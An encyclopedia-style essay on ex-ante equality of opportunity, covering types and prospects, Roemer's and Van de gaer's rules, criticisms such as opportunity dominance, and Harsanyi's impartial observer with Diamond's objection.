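# Ex-ante equality of opportunity: judging a society by the income prospects of its groups

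## What does it mean to treat a group's income distribution as a person's prospect?

Ex-ante equality of opportunity is a criterion in ethics and welfare economics for judging how a society distributes income, or some other good such as health or schooling. To apply it, we sort people into groups by features they did not choose, such as their parents' income, their race or their sex, and assess how well the members of each group can expect to do. A society does well by this criterion when these prospects are good and differ little between groups. The criterion is called "ex ante", Latin for "beforehand", because it concerns people's chances before effort and luck have shaped their incomes.

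*Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues, 2026) describes a society in which 20% of people have rich parents, 80% have poor parents, and everyone earns either $1 or $2. Of those with rich parents, 90% earn $2, compared with 40% of those with poor parents. In a society of 100 people, that means 18 of the 20 with rich parents earn $2, as do 32 of the 80 with poor parents. Half the population therefore earns $2 and the average income is $1.50, but people with rich parents average $1.90 and people with poor parents average $1.40.

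On the ex-ante view, these counts also describe each person's chances: if 40% of the people with poor parents earn $2, a person with poor parents faces a 40% chance of earning $2. A name drawn at random from the 80 has a 40% chance of belonging to a $2 earner, because 32 of them earn $2. But the ex-ante view assigns that 40% to each of the 80 people without any random draw, as their prospect before they decided how hard to work. If one woman with poor parents earns $2 and her neighbour, also with poor parents, earns $1, both started with the same chance on this view.

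A prospect, in this sense, is a list of possible incomes with a probability for each. For a person with poor parents, it is $1 with probability 0.6 and $2 with probability 0.4. Ferreira and Peragine (2015), in *Equality of Opportunity*, cautiously offer one "plausible interpretation" of a group's average income, which treats the frequency of each income in the group as its probability for a member who has not yet chosen how much effort to make. They add that the choice of effort must then contain a random element. Wienand and colleagues are less cautious and treat the observed distributions as "objective income prospects".

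The 40% is a slightly odd kind of chance because it doesn't depend on what a person chooses. It averages over the people who went after the $2 and the people who didn't, so it would be the same if 32 people had tried and all had succeeded, or if all 80 had tried and 48 had been unlucky. Arneson, in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare* (1989), instead defines an opportunity as "a chance of getting a good if one seeks it". He pictures each person at the start of adult life facing a decision tree, with a probability for every outcome of every choice, and calls opportunities equal when the trees offer equivalent prospects.

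### Circumstances, effort and types

Circumstances are the features of a person's situation for which society does not hold the person responsible, usually parental income, race and sex. Effort is anything that affects a person's outcome and for which society does hold the person responsible, including years of schooling and risks knowingly taken as well as hard work. Where to draw the line between the two is a moral question, and people answer it differently. Ferreira and Peragine observe that conservatives tend to keep the list of circumstances short, while progressives tend to see choices themselves as products of social background. In *Equality of Opportunity*, Roemer and Trannoy (2013) treat the degree of responsibility as a parameter that each society sets for itself, so each gets its own version of the theory.

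Luck does not fit neatly into either circumstances or effort. Philosophers distinguish option luck, which comes from a gamble the person chose to take, from brute luck, which does not. Being born into a poor family is brute luck, and so is losing one's house to a storm. Nearly everyone in this literature agrees that people should be compensated for bad luck in their social background, but they disagree about inherited talent. Accidents later in life are also hard to account for in practice, because the available data rarely include them. Ferreira and Peragine assign every kind of luck to either circumstances or effort, and note that some other economists treat it as a third factor.

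A type is the group of people who share the same circumstances. A partition divides the whole population into types, with each person in exactly one. The rich/poor example uses the simplest partition. *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity* (Roemer 2024) gives a fuller one with five circumstances. Sex, race and a rural or urban upbringing take two values each, while parental income and IQ take four each, which makes 2³ × 4² = 128 types. In a population of about a million, the average type has some 8,000 members. Roemer thinks this is enough to be fairly confident that a type's income distribution reflects its circumstances rather than who happened to be in it. He also asks for a theory from social science of how these circumstances cause incomes to differ.

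Wienand and colleagues call the list of prospects, one for each type, an opportunity profile. They define a society as an opportunity profile together with each type's share of the population. In the example, where the income levels are $1 and $2, the rich type has the prospect (0.1, 0.9) and a population share of 0.2, and the poor type has the prospect (0.6, 0.4) and a share of 0.8.

Two principles turn this description into a moral view. The compensation principle says that society should remove inequalities due to circumstances, such as the gap here between a 90% chance and a 40% chance. A reward principle sets how much inequality is acceptable among people of the same type, such as between the 32 people with poor parents who earn $2 and the 48 who earn $1. Many reward principles rest on an idea that Tungodden, an economist who has studied the tension between the two principles, takes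 from Roemer, which is that society should not protect people against the consequences of causes within their control.

The reward principle can take different forms. Fleurbaey and Peragine, in *Ex Ante Versus Ex Post Equality of Opportunity* (2013), distinguish "liberal reward", under which the state does not redistribute between people with identical circumstances, from "utilitarian reward", under which only the sum of outcomes within a type matters, not their spread. A policy can easily satisfy compensation while violating reward, or the reverse. Ferreira and Peragine give an example of each: giving everyone the same income satisfies compensation but violates reward, and complete laissez-faire does the opposite.

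### Three moments and two meanings of "ex ante"

The chances in the example can be assessed at three moments. The first is the pre-type standpoint, the imagined position of someone who does not yet know which type they will belong to. Everyone's chance of $2 is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. Once people know their types, but before effort and luck have settled their incomes, the chance is 0.9 for some and 0.4 for the rest. After incomes are settled, no chances remain, and 50 people have $2 and 50 have $1.

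An ex-ante evaluator judges opportunity at the middle moment, when people's types are known but their efforts are not. An ex-post evaluator judges it at the end, by comparing people of different types who exerted the same effort. Ferreira and Peragine lay the population out as a grid, with a row for each type, a column for each degree of effort and an income in every cell. The ex-ante evaluator compares whole rows, and the ex-post evaluator compares the cells within a column. Fleurbaey and Peragine prove that the two approaches conflict, even though they seem to serve the same ideal.

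Fleurbaey and Peragine say that their distinction between ex ante and ex post does not always match a real sequence in time, and that they use it because it is convenient for intuition. Ferreira and Peragine go further in a footnote. They explain that in the study of risk the terms refer to when uncertainty resolves, whereas here there is no uncertainty and the order concerns only the choice of effort. This is in tension with their suggestion, a few pages later, that a type's frequencies can serve as probabilities. An economist has to reconstruct people's chances from a finished income distribution, and the ex-ante criterion depends on that reconstruction being justified.

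The vocabulary can be confusing because game theorists use "ex-ante" and "ex-post" for different moments. Their usage goes back to *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players, I–III* (Harsanyi, 1967), which studied games in which players do not know everything about one another and showed how to replace many of them with games that begin with a lottery conducted by nature. Brown University's *Bayesian Games* (2025), a set of lecture notes, divides such a game into three phases. In the ex-ante phase, no player knows any type, including her own. In the interim phase, each player knows only her own type, and in the ex-post phase, each knows everyone's.

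| Moment | Chance of $2 in the example | Name in the equality-of-opportunity literature | Name in game theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before type is known | 0.5 for everyone | No settled name; here, the pre-type standpoint | Ex ante |
| Type known, effort and luck still open | 0.9 or 0.4 | Ex ante | Interim |
| Everything settled | None left: each person has $1 or $2 | Ex post | Ex post |

The match is loose in places. In game theory, a player's type is private knowledge, which Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, describes as the player's "tastes and thoughts". In the equality-of-opportunity literature, a type is a group that a statistician can identify in a survey. The last row also pairs knowing everyone's type with knowing how hard everyone worked, which is different information. Battigalli also warns his students that the ex-ante phase in game theory is only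 a metaphor. The analysis proceeds as if players began in shared ignorance and then learned their types, though nobody supposes that this happens.

Mixing up the two usages would change the verdict on reforms. Suppose a reform gives both types an even chance of $2. From the pre-type standpoint, the reform changes nothing, because everyone's chance was already 0.5. At the middle moment, it raises the chance of a person with poor parents from 0.4 to 0.5 and lowers that of a person with rich parents from 0.9 to 0.5. Timing matters elsewhere in economics too. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, distinguish six concepts of efficiency, partly by the stage at which one evaluates people's welfare.

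### From Rawls to Van de gaer

For much of the twentieth century, economists judged distributions only by outcomes, meaning the welfare or income each person ended up with. John Rawls helped to change that. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked which principles people would agree on if none of them knew "his place in society, his class position or social status", a device now called the veil of ignorance. He concluded that, once basic liberties are secure, institutions should do as much as possible for those with the smallest share of "primary goods", such as income and wealth. He held people responsible for what they then made of their share.

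Ronald Dworkin gave responsibility a more explicit role in two articles of 1981. He argued that society should equalise people's resources, including unchosen ones such as talent and health, and leave people to bear the cost of their own preferences. Others do not owe champagne to a person who likes it and is content to like it. Arneson and the philosopher G. A. Cohen both replied in 1989. Cohen thought that Dworkin held people responsible for the wrong things, because circumstances shape preferences too. Roemer and Trannoy illustrate the disagreement with a child who grows up poor, struggles at a badly funded school and comes to dislike education. Dworkin would presumably hold the adult responsible for the low wage that follows, and Cohen would not. Cohen called his own ideal "equal access to advantage", while Arneson argued for equal opportunity for welfare.

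In 1993 two economists, working independently, put ideas of this kind into formulas. John Roemer proposed measuring a person's effort by their income rank within their type, so people at the 60th percentile of two different types count as having tried equally hard. Under his ex-post rule, policy should raise the lowest income found at each rank. Dirk Van de gaer proposed valuing each type's opportunities by its average income and ranking societies by the average income of their worst-off type, which is the rule economists now associate with the ex-ante view.

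In the rich/poor example both rules give $1.40, because at every rank the income of people with poor parents is no higher than that of people with rich parents. The results can differ only when no single type has the lowest income at every rank. In a footnote to *Equality of opportunity* (2002), Roemer lists the worst-off type's average among the alternatives to his own rule and says he has no strong preference between them.

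### Ranking whole societies

A comparison of three societies, each with the same two types in the same proportions, shows that Van de gaer's rule does more than measure a gap.

| Society | Chance of $2, rich parents | Chance of $2, poor parents | Gap | Average income of the worst-off type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | $1.40 |
| Equalised | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | $1.50 |
| Levelled down | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1.00 |

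An index of inequality of opportunity that measures only the gap between types gives the equalised and levelled-down societies the same perfect score and ranks both above the original. That is fine for a measure of inequality, but it is hard to accept as a judgement of which society is better, since in the levelled-down society everyone is certain to earn $1 and both types have worse prospects than they had originally. Wienand and colleagues rule out such rankings with their first axiom, under which one society is better than another if every type's prospect is at least as good and some type's is better. Roemer and Trannoy likewise argue that policy should not aim to make opportunities identical at a low level.

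On the ex-ante view, a utilitarian who looks only at the overall distribution of incomes makes the opposite mistake. Half the population earns $2 in both the original and the equalised society, so this utilitarian judges the two societies equally good. They differ only in which incomes go to which type. Roemer concludes more generally that finding an equal-opportunity policy requires knowing the distribution of outcomes within each type, not just the set of final outcomes.

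An evaluator who cares about both the level of prospects and the gaps between them must decide how to weigh one against the other. Van de gaer's rule is an extreme case. If the rich type's chance of $2 rose from 0.9 to 1 while the poor type's fell from 0.4 to 0.39, average income would rise slightly, from $1.50 to about $1.51, but the change would be a loss under the rule because the worst-off type's average would fall by a cent. Other evaluators might accept the change. An evaluator's inequality-of-opportunity aversion is how much average welfare they would give up to make the prospects of types more equal. Wienand and colleagues write it as θ in a welfare formula that separates economic efficiency from a penalty for unequal opportunity.

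## Why might a group's distribution stand for one member's prospect?

One might give three reasons for assigning the 40% chance of $2 to every person with poor parents. Perhaps the incomes that people of a type earn show what any of them could have earned. Perhaps nobody is responsible for how hard people of their type tend to work, so the type's whole pattern of effort is part of each member's starting point. Or perhaps 40% is the best estimate for someone when we know only her type. These reasons often appear together, but they rest on different assumptions and justify different conclusions.

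### What other members of the type achieved

Aaberge, Mogstad and Peragine (2011), in *Measuring long-term inequality of opportunity*, studied the incomes of Norwegians over their working lives. In their ex-ante analysis, they interpret each type's distribution of outcomes as its members' "opportunity set". In a 2010 version of the paper, they explain that a type's income distribution at a given time represents the opportunities open to anyone in the type, and they trace this approach to Van de gaer, Kranich and Peragine.

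The idea of judging people's situations by their options rather than their results comes largely from the economist Amartya Sen. Roemer and Trannoy illustrate his view with a rich man on hunger strike and a poor man who is starving. Both go without food, but only the rich man could eat. Surveys don't record people's options, so economists infer them from the results of similar people. If 32 of 80 people with poor parents earn $2, having poor parents at least does not rule out earning $2.

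That inference is sound, but it isn't enough to distinguish the types' opportunities in the rich/poor example, where some people of each type earn $1 and some earn $2. If an opportunity set were only the list of incomes that members of a type have reached, both types would have the same set and there would be no inequality of opportunity. The inequality appears only when we count how many people reached each income. By using averages, Van de gaer's rule treats the frequency of an income within a type as a measure of how open that income is to its members.

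Fleurbaey and Peragine instead define an opportunity set as a list of pairs, each giving a level of effort and the outcome it would bring to someone of that type. The number of people who choose each level of effort affects the type's average income but not this list. The two imaginary societies below both produce exactly the same incomes as the rich/poor example, but for different reasons.

| Society | Type | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Chance of $2 |
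|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven effort | Rich parents | 10% of people, earning $1 | 50%, earning $2 | 40%, earning $2 | 0.9 |
| Uneven effort | Poor parents | 60%, earning $1 | 20%, earning $2 | 20%, earning $2 | 0.4 |
| Uneven pay | Rich parents | 10%, earning $1 | 50%, earning $2 | 40%, earning $2 | 0.9 |
| Uneven pay | Poor parents | 10%, earning $1 | 50%, earning $1 | 40%, earning $2 | 0.4 |

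In the society with uneven effort, the same effort earns the same income whoever your parents are. The two types have identical opportunity sets by Fleurbaey and Peragine's definition, and the income gap between them arises because more people with poor parents make a low effort. In the society with uneven pay, both types try equally hard, but a medium effort earns $2 only for people with rich parents. An economist who knows only people's types and incomes cannot tell these societies apart, and Van de gaer's rule values both at $1.40.

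Van de gaer seems to accept that this is a problem. Hild and Voorhoeve (2004), in *Equality of Opportunity and Opportunity Dominance*, report that he would apply his criterion only where the factors that may legitimately affect income are distributed in the same way in every type. The criterion would then apply to the society with uneven pay but not to the one with uneven effort.

Fleurbaey and Peragine avoid a related gap in the evidence by assuming that every type includes people at every level of effort. If nobody with poor parents had ever made a high effort, we could not tell from the data what it would have earned them. A group's incomes can also include some that only certain members could reach. Hild and Voorhoeve point out that it makes little sense to value a white person's options at the average income of white people, since some white people lack the abilities needed for the degrees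 that lead to the highest incomes. This objection matters to anyone who considers ability a legitimate source of inequality, and Van de gaer's restriction does not resolve it.

### Effort as part of the starting point

In 2002, Roemer wrote that levelling the playing field means making a person's final condition depend, as far as possible, only on effort. But effort depends partly on circumstances. Roemer and Trannoy give the example of years of schooling, which a person partly chooses but her background heavily influences. They therefore treat the distribution of effort within a type as a fact about the type, and argue that we should not hold people responsible for belonging to a type with "a poor distribution of effort".

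This is the thinking behind Roemer's rank measure. A person's *degree* of effort, as opposed to her *level* of effort, is the share of her type who made no more effort than she did. In one of Roemer and Trannoy's examples, effort is the quality of a person's lifestyle, which is spread evenly from 0 to 1 among the poor and from 0.5 to 1.5 among the rich. A poor person with a lifestyle of 0.8 has a degree of effort of 0.8. A rich person with the same lifestyle has a degree of 0.3, and would need a lifestyle of 1.3 to reach a degree of 0.8.

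If we accept this measure, the ex-ante view becomes much easier to defend. Each tenth of the ranks contains a tenth of every type, so types cannot differ in how hard their members try. Two types have the same income distribution exactly when people at every rank earn the same in both, and any gap between the distributions must come from circumstances. This is why Roemer and Trannoy can say that full equality of opportunity gives members of every type "the same chances". In both societies in the table, the middle person in the rich type earns $2 and the middle person in the poor type earns $1. Roemer would say these two people have tried equally hard, so he would find the two societies equally unfair.

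The measure is also convenient because surveys rarely record effort. If income always rises with effort within a type, researchers can infer a person's degree of effort from her place in her type's income distribution. This inference can fail when luck affects income or when people put effort into things that don't raise it.

In his 2024 paper, Roemer compares Jack, a white man from an advantaged background, with Jill, a black woman from a disadvantaged one. He counts their efforts as equal because they hold the same rank in their types, even though Jack may have spent many more hours studying. He adds that this makes sense only if we have a causal theory of why Jill's circumstances made studying harder for her.

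Many people would object that Jack still did the studying, even if his parents encouraged him, and that a person whose background discouraged her is still responsible for the hours she didn't put in. The philosopher Brian Barry recommended rewarding absolute rather than relative effort. Fleurbaey shares Dworkin's view that people are responsible for their preferences. Hild and Voorhoeve mention a further argument about higher education, that if a university's purpose gives it reason to treat keen and reluctant students differently, it has that reason wherever the keenness came from.

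Roemer replies that we should judge people against others who faced the same circumstances. Jill gets credit for how she did compared with women like her, and no blame for what holds all of them back. Some constraints are psychological, and Roemer judges which actions are accessible to members of a type by what those members actually do. He also thinks children are not responsible for anything they do before an age of consent, which he places in adolescence. Jack presumably did much of his studying before then, so on this view at least part of his lead counts as a circumstance, whatever we think about ranks.

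The point about childhood is persuasive, but it covers only some of the effort that affects people's incomes. For adults, the argument seems to infer too much about the individual from the group. No single person determines how effort varies within a large type, but each can still be responsible for her own effort, just as a voter is responsible for her vote even though she doesn't decide a national election. To excuse people for the whole difference between their type's effort and another's, Roemer must also claim that circumstances caused all of it, which is presumably why he insists on a causal theory.

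Hild and Voorhoeve show what can go wrong when circumstances did not cause the difference. They imagine a population made up of three equal groups:

- People who know the risks of smoking but care little about their health, and smoke 10 to 20 cigarettes a day.
- People who know the risks and care about their health, and smoke 0 to 5 a day.
- People who care about their health but underestimate the risks because of a misleading advertising campaign, and smoke 5 to 15 a day.

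The circumstance here is exposure to the campaign, so the people who know the risks form one type and the people whom the campaign misled form the other. The heaviest smokers in the two types smoke 20 and 15 a day respectively. Roemer's method treats them as having tried equally hard to stay healthy, which implies that being misled was an advantage! (Among the lightest smokers the comparison goes the other way, with 0 a day for the informed and 5 for the misled.)

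Comparing averages, as Van de gaer does, gives a better answer here but still understates the campaign's harm. If people are spread evenly over each range, the misled average 10 cigarettes a day and the informed average 8.75, so the campaign looks slightly harmful. But informed people who care about their health average only 2.5, so the campaign quadrupled smoking among health-conscious people. The comparison between types misses most of this increase because all the reckless smokers are in the informed type and raise its average.

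Roemer has little patience with counterexamples from philosophers, who he says "delight in constructing hypothetical examples". In his view, social scientists only need to get things approximately right. But he mainly means examples in which the economist has overlooked a circumstance, and no circumstance has been overlooked here. The method fails because people's concern for their health differs between the types for reasons unrelated to the campaign.

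There is some evidence that the choice between absolute and relative effort can matter less in practice than it seems. Roemer and Trannoy report that Jusot and colleagues measured health inequality in France both ways and found that the choice made little difference. That finding covers only one outcome in one country, and it doesn't show which measure is right.

### The best estimate for a stranger

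The third justification requires much less. If all you know about someone is that she has poor parents, 0.4 is a sensible probability that she earns $2. You don't need to believe that everyone with poor parents could have earned $2, or that effort is a circumstance. Roemer and Trannoy take a similar step in their health example, where they assume that each type is large enough for the share of its members who contract a disease to equal a member's probability of contracting it.

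But this probability depends on what you know. If you learn that the person left school at 15, you should probably lower it, and if you learn that she is an engineer, you should raise it. She already knows these things about herself, so she might not put her own chance at 0.4.

The same reasoning works for groups that have nothing to do with fairness. If half the people whose surnames begin with M earn $2, 0.5 is a reasonable probability that a stranger known only by that initial earns $2, but nobody thinks her opportunities depend on her initial. We need some other argument, such as the causal theory Roemer asks for, to explain why parental income or race matters and an initial doesn't.

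For some purposes an estimate is enough. An official who sets school budgets can't predict how a particular child will turn out, but may know a good deal about the backgrounds of the children at each school, and can reasonably use the frequencies for each background to decide where money would help most. But Wienand and colleagues call such prospects "objective", and a probability that changes whenever the evaluator learns something new isn't an objective feature of the person's situation. For the frequency to be a chance that each member faces, members of the group must also be alike in the unrecorded circumstances, other than effort and luck, that affect income.

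### Reading a child's future from people born forty years earlier

Even an estimate of someone's prospect has to come from other people's incomes. A girl born to poor parents in 2026 has no adult income yet, so an economist might estimate her prospect from people born to poor parents in 1986, who are now 40. If 40% of them earn $2, the economist gives her a 40% chance of $2. This assumes that schools and employers will treat her much as they treated people born 40 years before her.

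This assumption can fail over much shorter periods. Wienand and colleagues study Americans born between the 1940s and the 1980s, and report that income mobility was substantially lower for those born in the 1960s than for those born in the 1950s. Anyone who had used the 1950s group to predict the prospects of the 1960s group would have underestimated how closely those prospects followed parental income.

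The delay makes reforms especially hard to judge. Suppose a country opens free nurseries in 2026. The first children to attend will reach 40 in the 2060s, and until then the incomes of 40-year-olds will reflect no direct benefit from attending. An evaluator who applies the ex-ante criterion to those incomes will give the reform no credit for improving the children's prospects.

Forecasting the girl's income instead would require predicting what other children do, since her income depends partly on their choices. Roemer and Trannoy describe a simulation by Keane and Roemer of large subsidies for disadvantaged young Americans who go to college. With wages held fixed, the subsidies raised attendance among men from the two most disadvantaged types by 37 and 20 percentage points. When the simulation let graduates' pay fall as their numbers grew, the increases were only 21.4 and 6.6 points. The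 incomes of past graduates are therefore a poor guide to what graduates would earn if there were many more of them.

The age at which we measure income matters too. Aaberge and colleagues note that a single year's income includes temporary gains and losses, which average out over time. Incomes also tend to grow faster for people who earn more over their lives, so measuring early in people's careers understates long-term inequality. For the same reasons, a person's rank in one year's incomes is an unreliable guide to her degree of effort. Aaberge and colleagues therefore use incomes over the whole working life. That gives a fuller record of what each person earned, but it makes the gap longer, because people finishing their careers in 2026 were born in about 1960.

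### Is an accessible income the same as a probable one?

Even if we could solve these problems of prediction, and the girl's chance of earning $2 really were 40%, we still wouldn't know whether $2 is open to her. She might be able to earn it but be likely to choose $1 work that she enjoys more. Similarly, Sen's hunger striker will almost certainly go without food today, though he could easily eat. Or the girl might want the $2 badly but face a barrier that only 40% of people like her get past.

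Hild and Voorhoeve show how much this can matter with figures on American incomes in 1999. They treat race as the only circumstance and education as the only factor that may legitimately affect income. Before any policy, white people averaged $31,426, black people $23,306 and everyone else, including Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, $30,919. Hild and Voorhoeve then consider policies that charge or pay every member of a racial group the same amount and lose 20 cents of each dollar redistributed. The best policy under Van de gaer's rule makes the three averages equal. It charges each white person $1,157 and each person in the third group $650, and pays each black person $6,963.

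| Education | White, Van de gaer's policy | Black, Van de gaer's policy | Other, Van de gaer's policy | Lowest of the three, Roemer's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No high-school degree | $13,728 | $18,911 | $12,479 | $12,945 |
| High-school degree | $22,665 | $26,897 | $19,549 | $21,882 |
| Some college, no degree | $26,773 | $31,408 | $21,680 | $25,990 |
| Associate degree | $30,959 | $36,118 | $28,119 | $30,176 |
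| Bachelor's degree or more | $53,051 | $49,324 | $49,316 | $52,268 |
| Group average | $30,269 | $30,269 | $30,269 | |

Under Van de gaer's policy all three groups have the same average income, but people in the third group earn less than people in the other two at every level of education. Their average is as high only because more of them have degrees. A member of that group who left high school without a degree pays $650 because other members did well, and it is strange to justify that by appealing to her opportunities.

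Hild and Voorhoeve propose the principle of opportunity dominance, which compares people only with others who have the same education. One policy dominates another if the worst-off racial group does at least as well under it at every level of education and better at some level. Ties are settled by comparing the next worst-off group. The last column of the table shows the lowest incomes under the policy that Roemer's rule picks when applied to levels of education rather than ranks. These incomes are higher at every level than the lowest incomes under Van de gaer's policy, so Roemer's policy dominates it.

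A defender of the ex-ante view could answer that the third group's extra schooling is an advantage of background, and that it is right to compensate the other groups for it. This repeats Roemer's argument about effort and requires the same evidence that circumstances caused the difference. Without that evidence, a type's average income mixes what its members could achieve with what they chose.

Opportunity dominance often fails to rank two policies, for instance when one does more for the worst-off graduates and the other does more for the worst-off people without a high-school degree. It also requires data on whatever we hold people responsible for. Education is easy to record, but as Roemer and Trannoy point out, effort is mostly private information and data on it are usually missing. Economists can calculate a type's income distribution without such data, which is a large part of its appeal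 to them. Hild and Voorhoeve would be willing to apply their principle directly to people's options if anyone could work out what those options were and how much they were worth.

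## What would someone choose before learning their type?

Even if we could measure everything we needed to, and each type's income distribution were the prospect facing each of its members, we would still have to decide which of two societies offers the better set of prospects. People might favour their own type when making that judgment. A common way to avoid this bias is to ask what someone would choose from the pre-type standpoint, where she doesn't yet know her type. But in the best-known version of this thought experiment, she has no reason to care about the gap between types.

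### An equal chance of being anyone

The best-known form of this question comes from John Harsanyi, who sketched it in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953) and developed it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, explain the idea with a poor person who recommends an income distribution that heavily favours the poor. Others can't tell whether she is being fair or looking after herself. If she didn't know her own place in the distribution, or anything else about herself that might sway her, we could call her recommendation impartial.

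Harsanyi modeled this ignorance as a lottery. His "impartial observer" has an equal chance of being each member of society, so in a society of 100 people she has a 1% chance of being any particular one. The equal chances come from Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, under which someone with no reason to think one possibility more likely than another should give them the same probability. Mongin and Pivato point out that this principle concerns how to handle ignorance and doesn't assume that equality is valuable.

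In Harsanyi's mature version, the observer imagines having the other person's tastes as well as their income. When she compares how two policies would affect a particular person, she adopts that person's own preferences, an assumption economists call the acceptance principle. Harsanyi also assumed that the observer and the people she imagines being all satisfy John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms of rational choice between gambles. The most important axiom here is independence, which implies, for example, that if you prefer a holiday in Rome to one in Paris, you should also prefer a coin toss between Rome and staying at home to a coin toss between Paris and staying at home. Anyone who satisfies the axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, the average of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

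From these assumptions it follows that the observer ranks policies by the average of everyone's expected utility. In a society of n people, the value of a policy p is

W(p) = (1/n) × [U₁(p) + U₂(p) + … + Uₙ(p)],

where U₁(p) is the first person's expected utility under the policy, and so on. Harsanyi took this to be a proof of utilitarianism. Amartya Sen and others replied that utilities which describe people's choices between gambles may not measure how well their lives go.

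### How the types disappear

When a society contains types, the observer's lottery has two stages. She first draws a type, with a probability equal to its share of the population, and then draws an income from that type's prospect. To find her overall chance of a given income, she multiplies each type's population share by the probability of that income within the type, and adds the results. In the rich/poor example, this gives everyone a 50% chance of $2 before learning their type.

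But half the population earns $2, so her chance of earning $2 equals the share of people who earn it. The same is true of every income level in every society. Once she merges the two lotteries, her prospect is the income distribution of the whole society, and it no longer matters which incomes go to which type.

Two societies, each with two types of equal size, show what this means.

| | Type 1's chance of $2 | Type 2's chance of $2 | Observer's overall chance of $2 |
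|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Society B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Income depends entirely on type in society A and not at all in society B. An observer who merges the lotteries is indifferent between the two societies, because she has an even chance of $1 or $2 in either one.

Making her more cautious about risk wouldn't lead her to prefer either society, because the risk of ending up with $1 is the same in both. Replacing expected utility with another rule, such as choosing the society with the best worst income, doesn't help either, since the worst income is $1 in both. Any rule based only on the final odds will rank A and B equally. The information about types is lost when she merges the lotteries, before she applies any theory of rational choice.

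If the observer cares only about her own income, her indifference is sensible. A gambler wouldn't normally pay more for a lottery ticket just because the draw has two stages. But we wanted to use her choice to judge what is fair to everyone, and in society A half the population is born with no chance of getting $2.

### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond made a closely related objection to Harsanyi. Suppose Ann and Bob both need a kidney, only one is available, and giving it to either would be equally good. Diamond thought a fair-minded person might prefer tossing a coin to giving the kidney to Ann, because the toss gives Bob a "fair shake". The independence axiom rules out this preference if we apply it to society's preferences. Because giving the kidney to Bob is as good as giving it to Ann, the axiom implies that a coin toss between them is as good as a toss that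 Ann wins either way, which is the same as giving her the kidney.

Harsanyi answered in 1975 that "the great lottery of (pre-)life" had already given every child an equal chance of being each individual, so there was no need for another lottery. He also defended applying the independence axiom to society, arguing that we should follow, "if anything, higher standards of rationality" when we act for others than when we act for ourselves. Sen didn't accept that higher standards of rationality required the axiom. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) adds that Harsanyi's assumptions prevent society from being more averse to risk than its members, which doesn't seem like a higher standard.

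The reply about the lottery of pre-life is hard to accept. Harsanyi introduced that lottery as a thought experiment, and unlike a coin toss, it gave Bob no actual chance of getting the kidney. If an imaginary draw before birth were enough to make an allocation fair, a society that reserved every good job for one caste would be fair too.

The choice between societies A and B resembles Diamond's example, with types in place of Ann and Bob. In Diamond's example, a coin gives Bob a 50% chance whatever he does. But the even odds in society B may only mean that half of each type earns $2, perhaps because that half worked harder. Diamond's argument favours B only if the share of a type that earns $2 is also each member's real chance of earning it, and the thought experiment doesn't show that it is.

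### Accidents of birth and life chances

Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2010), in *Generalized utilitarianism and Harsanyi's impartial observer theorem*, keep the two lotteries apart. They call the imaginary lottery over who the observer will be an identity lottery, or "accidents of birth". The risks that people actually face in their lives are outcome lotteries, or "life chances". The observer faces the identity lottery herself, but it is the people she imagines becoming who face the outcome lotteries. Grant and colleagues therefore require each agent to satisfy independence only for the lotteries that the agent faces. Their three main axioms are:

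- **Acceptance:** if the observer knows which person she will be, she ranks life chances as that person does.
- **Individual independence:** each person satisfies the independence axiom when choosing between life chances.
- **Observer independence:** the observer satisfies the independence axiom when she randomises over identities while leaving life chances as they are.

They also assume that people disagree enough for no policy under consideration to be worse for someone without being better for someone else. The observer then values a society as

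V = z₁φ₁(U₁) + z₂φ₂(U₂) + … + zₙφₙ(Uₙ),

where z₁ is her chance of being the first person, U₁ is that person's expected utility, and φ₁ is an increasing function that converts it into the observer's own valuation. If every φ is a straight line, this reduces to Harsanyi's formula with the chances as weights. If φ is concave, meaning that it flattens as it rises, then an improvement in someone's prospects counts for more when those prospects are poor.

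Suppose each type is one person, $1 has a utility of 0, $2 has a utility of 1, and φ is the square root. The observer values society A at ½ × √1 + ½ × √0 = 0.5. She values society B at ½ × √0.5 + ½ × √0.5, which is about 0.71, so she prefers B. The values differ because she takes the square root after averaging over life chances and before averaging over identities.

The three axioms allow this preference but don't require it. Grant and colleagues derive it from a further axiom, a preference for life chances, under which an observer who could put the same randomisation in either lottery would rather put it in people's lives. They prove that she satisfies this axiom exactly when every φ is concave. If she is instead indifferent between life chances and accidents of birth, every φ must be a straight line and the result is utilitarianism, even without the assumption of individual independence.

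The indifference follows from Harsanyi's independence axiom, which he applied to mixtures of identities and outcomes together, so he never listed it as a separate assumption. Someone who accepts Diamond's objection and prefers the coin toss can therefore still apply independence to the observer's lotteries over identities and, separately, to each individual's lotteries over outcomes.

However, the axioms also allow an observer to prefer society A. Grant and colleagues imagine people who are extremely averse to risk and an observer who hardly minds it. She might want people to "know their fates" at birth, because uncertainty would make their lives miserable but barely bothers her behind the veil. Someone who thinks B is fairer could reply that a real chance of $2 is worth some anxiety, but the theorem doesn't settle that moral question.

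The observer may also care about who bears a risk. If two people would benefit equally from a good but one is calmer about a coin toss for it, she might prefer to face the toss as the calmer person. Giving each person a separate φ allows for this preference, but it requires her to know a great deal about them. Mongin and Pivato doubt that she can always know enough. She can imagine some of what it was like to be Cleopatra or Shakespeare, but presumably not all of it.

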